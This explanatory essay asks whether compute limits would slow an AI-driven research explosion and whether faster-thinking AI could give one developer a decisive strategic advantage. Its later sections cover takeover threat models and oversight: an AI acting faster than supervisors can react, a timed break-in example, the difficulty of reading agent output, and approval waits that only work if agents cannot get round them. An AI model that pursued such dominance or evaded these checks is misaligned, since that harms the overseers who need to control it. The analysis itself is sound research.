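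Yudkowsky suggests a test for whether thinking or equipment limits a field. If a laboratory closes overnight so that its staff can sleep, their thinking must be the main limit. Astronomers schedule every minute on a large telescope, which points to equipment as the limit. AI companies run their chips day and night, so by this test equipment limits them at least partly.

How much this matters depends on how well researchers can replace experiments with thought. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power, σ is the percentage by which companies increase computing power per employee. The usual formula, with equal weights for computing power K and thinking labour L, is

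research effort = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, and L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows. Research effort then cannot rise above 2^(σ/(1 − σ)) times its starting level, however many researchers a company adds and however fast they think. The table shows the factor by which research effort rises when labour grows but computing power stays the same.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited labour |
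|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | no limit |

At a σ of 1, effort is the square root of K × L. Effort then has no ceiling, but computing power still reduces the returns to labour. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives computing power a weight of two thirds, so effort rises only as the cube root of labour. This cuts λ/β to a third, which puts it below 1 in the post's estimate.

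### Two estimates that cannot both be right

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on staff, wages, computing power and its price at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate σ for AI research. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used much more of it per employee. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58 from the size of this change. If that is right, thought can easily replace computing power, and AI researchers could keep speeding up progress on the same chips as long as λ is greater than β.

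Whitfill and Wu's second estimate accounts for the possibility that a small experiment may not show what works in a large model. They therefore counted the experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Each of these became more expensive relative to wages, because the largest models grew faster than computing became cheaper. This gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra thinking without extra experiments achieves nothing. Better algorithms do not increase the number of experiments in this version, because they improve the large models and the experiments equally. Progress could then accelerate only if ideas became easier to find as research advanced, which they consider implausible.

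The data are too weak to settle the question, with only 27 observations, one for each company and year. The staff figures include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research always used a third as much computing power as training, a ratio they took from a single news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption especially weakens the second estimate, because it implies that the number of large experiments never changed. However, if the first calculation had been right, adding the size of the largest models to it should have made no difference, but doing so changed the answer completely.

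### Davidson's reply to the bottleneck argument

Some critics of the idea of a software-driven explosion take σ from other industries. One estimate for American manufacturing is 0.7. If it also applied to AI, even an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers could make progress on existing chips only five to six times faster. Tom Davidson answers this argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), and considers a maximum speed-up below tenfold implausible. With so much thinking available, researchers could choose experiments better, stop failures early, make every part of the software more efficient, and run smaller experiments, an option with no real equivalent in a washing-machine factory.

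Davidson also points out that the manufacturing data typically cover only about a twofold change in labour relative to equipment, whereas AI could increase the amount of thinking many thousandfold. The data cover more workers but not faster or more capable ones. Estimates of σ are higher over longer periods, perhaps because companies gradually learn to organise their work around whichever input has become plentiful. Fast AI researchers might reorganise in days or weeks.

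More efficient algorithms also allow more experiments on the same chips, at least on models of a given ability. In response to the objection about model size, Davidson argues that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of computing power. The number of experiments at the largest scale must therefore have fallen over the past decade, yet progress in algorithms did not slow down.

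In a discussion of a later post, one commenter objected that small experiments might become useless beyond some point. Researchers probably could not have developed reasoning models by experimenting only on models the size of GPT-2, because these were too weak to learn to reason. Another commenter suggested choosing a smaller final model, so that experiments could come close to its size. If a company trained a model with 10²⁵ operations instead of 10²⁸, it would give up a little over four years of progress in algorithms, which much faster research could soon recover. This now looks like a smaller sacrifice than it did in 2025, since most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

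Davidson's best guess is that σ lies between about 0.83 and 1. In the table, these two values give similar results for ten times the labour but very different ones for unlimited labour, so a shortage of computing power would matter mainly in the later stages. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that better software, without new hardware, could do as much within a year as a 100,000-fold increase in training computation. This range relies heavily on his judgement and conversations with AI researchers, because nobody has measured what happens when labour is that plentiful.

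### A company with only one week

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland, who both study the risks of advanced AI, ask instead how much an AI company would lose if its researchers were slower. They compare three imaginary companies that have the same total computing power but use it over different lengths of time.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
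|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | Average for a leading company | Mixed | Among the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

NormalCorp is a hypothetical future AI company with human staff. AutomatedCorp instead has 200,000 AI researchers who each think 50 times as fast as a person, so they experience one calendar year as 50. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what a third company, SlowCorp, does in a week. If so, AutomatedCorp should make progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and their best guess is 20 times. Anyone who thinks that slowing researchers down would seriously damage progress, but that speeding them up would hardly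 help, needs to explain why the present speed of human thought is special.

They chose the staff numbers to allow for crowding. SlowCorp has a fifth of NormalCorp's staff, and they assume λ is about 0.7 over that range. AutomatedCorp has 50 times NormalCorp's staff, with λ at only 0.3. Before allowing for computing power, the formula for research gives a roughly 150-fold increase in research effort from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, and a roughly 160-fold increase from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp. With equal weights and a σ of 1, a 160-fold increase in labour would speed up progress about 13 times. The guess of 20 therefore requires either a larger weight for labour or a substantial contribution from the researchers' greater ability.

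The comparison has some weaknesses. A week is a short time for people, who need time to get started. Companies also choose staff and chips to suit each other, so a large change in either direction could hurt. A farmer with a hundredth of the usual water would lose most of the crop, but a hundred times the usual water would not help much. Greenblatt and Lifland reply that AI companies are not at such a fixed balance, because the computing power they use has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012, and they cannot hire anyone who thinks 50 times as fast, whatever the salary. Still, today's methods have developed around today's staff, so some of SlowCorp's loss would come from using methods that don't suit its situation, and AutomatedCorp would not get an equal gain to match that part of the loss.

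### More code and a few more releases

By 2026 AI was doing enough programming to test how much a large increase in output at one stage increases the output of finished products. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. It compared developers who had just started using an AI tool with similarly active developers from the same week a year earlier, to avoid a comparison group that was already using AI elsewhere. The table shows the combined effect of three kinds of tool: automatic completion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

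| Output per developer | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes proposed for a project) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. The first figure includes agents that work alone. The second leaves them out because they cannot release software, as Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity*. Without these agents, commits rose by 140%, which is still far more than releases.

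Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to people, who still have to review, test and release what AI writes. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and later human effort at 0.25. With equal weights, the ceiling formula would then limit the increase at a single stage to 26%, however much code AI wrote. On four app marketplaces, developers published more new apps, but total use of new apps did not rise. The study could not measure quality directly and left out software that companies write for internal use, which includes most of the software behind AI research.

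Controlled trials of AI tools have become harder to run. In 2025 a randomised trial found that AI tools made experienced developers 19% slower. When METR (2026) ran a newer trial, many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, so the trial probably missed some of the people whom AI helps most. Some participants also ran several agents at once, which made their time on each task hard to measure. METR considers the newer result unreliable but thinks AI probably sped up developers more in early 2026 than it had a year earlier.

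### Inside an AI company

Anthropic's figures relate more directly to AI research. According to the company's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its software in May 2026. A typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though the company warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March, 130 research staff estimated how much more they produced with the newest model than without AI. The median estimate was four times as much, though Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

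The amount of code then rose even faster. Between July and September, code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level, and Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions in September, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the securities filing with these figures does not define "contribution" or specify how much of the code went into use without human changes.

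Research sped up much less. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in its August risk assessment that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, but probably not yet twice as fast. Suppose faster coding was AI's only effect and engineers wrote code 45 times as fast. By Amdahl's formula, a total speedup of less than 2 would then mean that writing code had taken up no more than about half of the work. The rest would have included choosing experiments, waiting for them to finish and interpreting the results.

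Claude has also begun to take over some of that other work. In one project that Anthropic describes, agents studied how a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's results and the best possible ones. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, which cost about $18,000. They designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and how to score it. The method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. The same difficulty underlies Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, because a team that can run many small experiments may still have to wait for a few large ones.

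Anthropic also measures who leads each part of its research. Claude led 26% of it in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time. The company has about 5,300 employees. So far, Anthropic has added a large number of AI workers and gained less than a doubling in speed. Heavy crowding, a shortage of computing power for experiments, or work that still has to wait for people could each explain this, and the published figures are not enough to separate the three.

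Claude did not work fully on its own in any area that Anthropic measured. In roughly two thirds of the research, it did large parts of the task under close human direction, so a faster model would save time there only until it had to wait for the next instruction. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot check code as quickly as Claude writes it. If people still had to do a tenth of the work at their old speed, Amdahl's formula would limit the total speedup to a factor of ten. Halving that share would double the limit, so at that stage an AI that can take over more kinds of work could speed up research more than one that does its present work faster.

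## Whether faster thinking would give a decisive strategic advantage

A developer whose AI systems did research much faster than anyone else's might be able to turn that lead into lasting dominance. The argument that it would do so has five premises:

1. Some AI system will think far faster in sequence than people and rival AI systems.
2. How fast someone can think in sequence limits the tasks that bring power.
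3. Those tasks do not consist mostly of waiting for the outside world.
4. Rivals cannot close the gap with greater numbers, existing knowledge or speed that they buy.
5. Extra speed keeps paying off until the lead becomes decisive.

If each of the five premises were 80% likely and independent of the others, all five would hold with a probability of about 33%. But they are linked, since a system that finds ways to avoid waiting, for example, is also more likely to keep benefiting from extra speed. An AI developer could also gain a decisive advantage in a way that has little to do with speed.

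### Faster than people or faster than rivals

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, imagines millions of copies of a model working at 10 to 100 times human speed. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* models a company that replaces each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Such a speed advantage over people seems plausible, because the fastest service described earlier writes text 140 times as fast as a person reads.

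A similar lead over other AI systems is harder to get. If every leading system thought 100 times as fast as a person, people would fall far behind, but no developer would gain an advantage over another. The fastest services on sale are roughly 6 to 14 times as fast as standard ones, but a rival can order the same kind of hardware. A developer could still pull ahead by keeping its fastest system for itself, or by keeping secret an algorithm that needs fewer steps.

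### What power depends on

Power also comes from money, factories, soldiers, legal authority and other people's loyalty, none of which faster thought produces directly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make this objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. They also doubt that AI will do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests.

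Strategy depends heavily on such judgements, and faster thinking does not supply the feedback that improves them. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) cites research finding that weather forecasters and chess masters develop real expertise, partly because they find out quickly whether they were right, while intelligence analysts and stockbrokers mostly do not. However fast a system thinks, it learns the result of an election only after people have voted. It can practise on past elections, but the next one may differ from them.

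It is still possible to forecast better than most people do. In a forecasting tournament described in the same paper, the best participants predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days ahead. Most of the best participants had no special knowledge of the subjects. One of their main methods was to work through everything that might make a prediction come true or fail. A faster thinker could do this more thoroughly before a deadline.

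The idea that faster thinking gives a decisive advantage fits conflicts best, because each side has to respond to the other's last move. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, taught that observing, deciding and acting faster than an opponent forces the opponent to respond to situations that have already changed. Extra staff can prepare more options for each move, but they still have to wait for the enemy's move before making the next one.

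### Waiting for the outside world

Suppose 10% of a project consists of delays that thought cannot shorten, such as growing cells or waiting for a permit. By Amdahl's formula, thinking 100 times as fast speeds up the project by a factor of

1 / (0.1 + 0.9/100) = 9.2

The project then spends 92% of its time waiting, and even instant thought would make it only ten times as fast as it was originally. The table applies the formula to four kinds of project, using illustrative figures for the share of time spent waiting.

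| Project | Assumed share of waiting | Speedup with thought 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instant thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| Software | 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| New drug | 60% | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Chip plant | 80% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Mathematicians do nearly all their work by thinking. A commenter on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* expects that a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians, all running at 1,000 times human speed, would make progress more than 1,000 times as fast. Software developers, by contrast, also have to wait for tests and for users' reactions. A new drug usually takes ten years or more, much of it spent on human trials, and a trial that measures five-year survival takes at least five years. A chip plant takes years to build and equip, and each wafer then takes about three months to go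 through hundreds of processing steps.

Faster thinking helps most in mathematics, but mathematical results usually bring power only after someone has used them to build something. Codebreaking is an exception, since a better method of attack could expose a rival's messages as soon as someone ran it.

Amodei lists five limits on what intelligence can achieve. Cells, machines and people work at their own speed, and many experiments have to be run one after another. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where researchers have many theories but too few results to choose between them. Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. Laws and habits change slowly, and an AI that respects them has to wait. Finally, the laws of physics limit what is possible. He expects these limits to hold AI back severely at first and less over time, as it finds ways around most of them.

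Missing data affects some subjects more than others. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* distinguishes between needing more or better data of a familiar kind and needing data about skills that existing data does not cover, such as operating machines in a factory. A fast system can write more mathematics problems for itself, but someone has to record factory work on site.

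### Fewer experiments and faster tools

Amdahl's formula assumes that the list of tasks stays the same, but a fast thinker may be able to shorten it. Suppose a project has ten rounds, each with nine weeks of thought followed by a week of waiting for an experiment. People would need 100 weeks. Thinking 100 times as fast reduces this to about 11 weeks. If a better choice of experiments then cuts the number of rounds from ten to four, the project takes 4.4 weeks. If a new instrument also gives each result in a day instead of a week, the project takes six and a half days, less than a hundredth of the original time. But someone has to build the instrument first, and that may also require slow experiments.

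According to Amodei, about one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter living things, arguably drives more than half of the progress in biology. He believes these discoveries could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers. For example, the gene-editing method CRISPR comes from a bacterial immune system that scientists had known about since the 1980s, but it took another 25 years for anyone to realise that it could edit genes in general. That delay suggests a shortage of insight more than of experiments. But he also thinks that many, perhaps most, of these discoveries don't depend on one another. If so, many AI researchers could pursue them at the same time.

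*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a century of technological progress could fit into a decade even if medicine and particle physics stood still, because the overall rate of progress is an average across fields. It adds that researchers could replace some experiments with simulations. This is a good argument for rapid progress overall, but a weaker one for a decisive advantage, which may depend on progress in a particular field. For example, a country that needs a new kind of aircraft to defeat its rival cannot use a century of progress in mathematics instead.

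Some readers think that even Amodei overestimates the delays. A commenter on a forum copy of *Machines of Loving Grace* expects human-like robots to make experiments at least ten times faster than working through people would. Another asks how anyone can be confident that the delays are unavoidable, when AI could give each one many times more thought than civilisation has ever given any subject. Nobody can rule out a way around them, but neither commenter shows how to learn a drug's long-term effects without waiting.

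Money can also reduce some delays. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models a laboratory that moves its budget to whichever tasks are slowing it down. Suppose people's tasks take two thirds of the budget and machines do everything else instantly. Amdahl's formula gives a speedup of 1.5. The laboratory can then spend the money it has saved on the people's tasks, which makes those 1.5 times as fast too, for a total speedup of at most 2.25. That limit rises to 4 if AI also takes over a quarter of the people's tasks, and to 225 if it takes over 90% of them. This works for tasks that go faster with more money, such as preparing samples, but it doesn't shorten a five-year trial.

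Jones cites an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, which found that the typical field had bottlenecks about as strong as those in Amdahl's law. In economics, he adds, a computer can do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take a lifetime by hand, yet our understanding of the economy has not improved nearly as much.

### Copied answers and rented speed

Rivals with many slower researchers can often compete on work that divides well, such as the proof of the Navier–Stokes result by 10,000 agents. Their numbers help less when the work does not divide, because a second copy of the same blueprint adds no value, as Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* notes.

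The leader's faster thinking may not protect its lead, however, if the slower side can copy its ideas instead of repeating the reasoning behind them. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) notes that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but took four more years to make its first bomb. The stolen designs reduced the thinking required, but Soviet engineers still had to produce the material and build the bomb. Stealing an AI model would save much more time, because its weights are a file that anyone with enough suitable chips can run at once.

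A rival can also rent speed. When a company offers its fastest service to the public, any customer who can pay gets the same speed, so buying it gives no lead over other customers. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson imagines an economy of emulated human brains that typically run about 1,000 times as fast as people. The cost of running a mind is roughly proportional to its speed, and no single group dominates because many competing groups can pay for fast minds.

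The seller can rent out its speed to pay for more chips, or keep it to preserve a lead. Kokotajlo thinks a leading project could run for about five years on money from investors or a government without selling its best discoveries. The seller can also raise its price or cut off a customer, and its government can forbid exports. Rented speed puts ordinary competitors on more equal terms, but it gives little protection to a country in conflict with the one where the computers are.

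### Races that the first by a microsecond wins

In high-frequency trading, where computers buy and sell shares automatically, a trader with a tiny lead can take all of the profit. When the price of a share changes on one exchange, offers at the old price remain on others for a moment, and the first trader to accept such an offer makes the profit. According to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, an average race for shares on the London market lasts 79 microseconds and is worth about two pounds. There are about 71,000 races a day for shares in 350 large companies. A person needs a fifth of a second to react to a signal, which is enough time for more than 2,000 average races in a row.

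*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) estimates that races to trade first are worth about $5 billion a year across the world's share markets. Six firms account for over 80% of both the wins and the losses, so the fastest firms regularly beat one another. A win is worth about two pounds and does not stop other firms from entering the next race. Buying speed is worthwhile for each of the six, but none has gained control of the market.

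Speed is valuable here partly because exchanges' rules require orders to be handled one at a time, in the order they arrive. Cramton, Budish and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, studied price differences between markets in Chicago and New York. Between 2005 and 2011, the time traders typically had to exploit such a difference fell from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the profit from each one hardly changed. They proposed that exchanges collect orders and process them together, for example every tenth of a second. A trader who is one millisecond ahead would then benefit only from news that arrives in the last millisecond before the deadline, which is about 1% of the time. The rest of the time, traders would have to compete on price.

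In many other contests, a small lead brings little advantage. A company that releases a program a week before its competitor gets a week of extra sales, and the second drug for a disease can sell as well as the first. A small lead becomes decisive only if the leader can stop others from catching up.

*My Takeaways From AI 2027* compares superintelligence with nuclear weapons. A country that has nuclear weapons, and knows that its rival will have them next year, has a strong incentive to use its advantage while it lasts. But the United States was the only nuclear power for four years and did not use its monopoly to prevent a Soviet bomb. It also had only about a dozen bombs in 1947. For its lead in knowledge to be decisive, the United States would have had to turn it into a lead in production and be willing to use it.

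### How large a lead is enough

Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, used history to estimate how large a lead a decisive advantage would require. He argued that at several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. A single warship of a new type could sometimes have defeated all the older ships combined. If AI makes technology advance 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of between four months and three years should give as large an advantage as 30 years did then. Leads of about that length are fairly common among technology projects. He therefore gave a probability of more than 30% that one AI project could gain a decisive advantage, even if progress was gradual and many projects took part.

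Kokotajlo later found a serious mistake in this argument, which he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. Suppose each project gains 100 ideas a year and the leader is three years ahead, so it has 300 ideas that the second project lacks. If both start to gain 1,000 ideas a year, the same 300 ideas are a lead of less than four months. By his historical estimate, a decisive lead is 30 years at the old pace, or 3,000 ideas. The leader is still 2,700 ideas short, and faster progress alone has not brought it any closer.

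The result depends on where the leader's ideas come from. If both projects make all their own discoveries, they are like two identical cars entering a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The leader would likewise keep its three-year lead, or 3,000 ideas at the new pace. But if 90% of its new ideas come from published work, which helps both projects, its lead in time shrinks sharply. Kokotajlo still thinks that doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a transition lasting several years would probably be enough for a company. He adds that a company need not defeat a government in war if it can take control of it through lobbying and activism. That route depends on persuasion, so Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts apply to it.

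Hanson has argued since a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky that progress comes mostly from many small improvements across the whole economy, so one project is unlikely to outpace everyone else combined. Bostrom argues that one project could do so if its system went from roughly human ability to far beyond it in days or weeks, because a second project would probably not be at the same stage and others would have little time to copy the first.

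Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, considers serial speed more important than the number of AI researchers. He accepts that returns diminish, but measures progress by the years it would otherwise have taken. The theories of 2110 may be only slightly better than those of 2100, but a project that had either in 2031 would be far ahead of everyone else. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* similarly estimates how long people alone would take to complete each step towards superintelligence, and then how much AI would speed up the work.

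This disagreement depends largely on whether a project can make most of its progress without the rest of the world. A company whose AI researchers did a century of useful work on its own computers would hardly need other people's publications, and Hanson's objection would be much weaker. If the researchers had to keep waiting for outside data, new chips or factories, their rivals would face the same delays. In August 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, so at least that developer was still far from the first situation.

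Limits on prediction could also reduce the value of a lead. If the errors in a forecast double every two days, measurements 1,000 times as accurate extend it by only about 20 days. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* says that such limits exist but that there is no reason to think people are already close to them. In some situations a fast system also doesn't need long forecasts, because it can wait to see what happens and still act before anyone else.

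### Acting before people can react

A system can act too fast for people to supervise it, even if it invents nothing. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital bought and sold shares so quickly that the firm lost about $440 million in 45 minutes, before its staff could find the fault. The software was not intelligent, and its speed gave Knight no advantage.

This kind of speed advantage requires much less than the five premises. The system only has to be faster than the people watching it and able to act through something that responds quickly, such as a computer network. The speed of rival AI systems matters only if someone uses them as guards.

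Suppose a break-in takes 30 steps, each of which depends on the one before. At each step, a skilled person thinks for ten minutes and the computers take 20 seconds to respond, so the whole attack takes over five hours. If the defenders need an hour to notice an intruder and disconnect the network, they stop the attack. A system that thinks 100 times as fast finishes in 13 minutes. But a system that thinks six times as fast would also finish within the hour, so any speed beyond that would not change the outcome.

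Supervisors face a similar problem when they read what an AI system writes. At the speeds given earlier, it would take about ten people to read everything a single agent writes at standard speed, and about 140 if the agent runs on the fastest service. People can read summaries or samples instead, but they may miss an important step.

Political decisions may suffer too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* presents a thought experiment in which the events of the past century happen ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, the decision would probably have been quite different and much riskier. Fast AI advisers could prepare the options sooner,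 but a president would still need time to understand them and consult other people.

Supervisors can use fast automatic monitors, or they can make the system wait. Stock exchanges stop trading automatically when prices move too far, which gives people time to find out what happened. An AI developer could likewise require a person's approval before an agent sends money, changes its own permissions or runs code on an outside system. A compulsory wait applies even to an attack that a monitor might not recognise, but it only helps if the agent cannot get around it and the person uses the time to check.

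Checks take time, however, so a developer that fears a faster rival has a reason to shorten them. Kokotajlo and his co-authors address this problem in *AI 2040*, a plan for delaying superintelligence, which he discussed on a Lawfare podcast. They imagine the United States and China making their AI research highly transparent to each other. Each country could then see whether the other was racing ahead, and would have less reason to remove its own safeguards out of fear.
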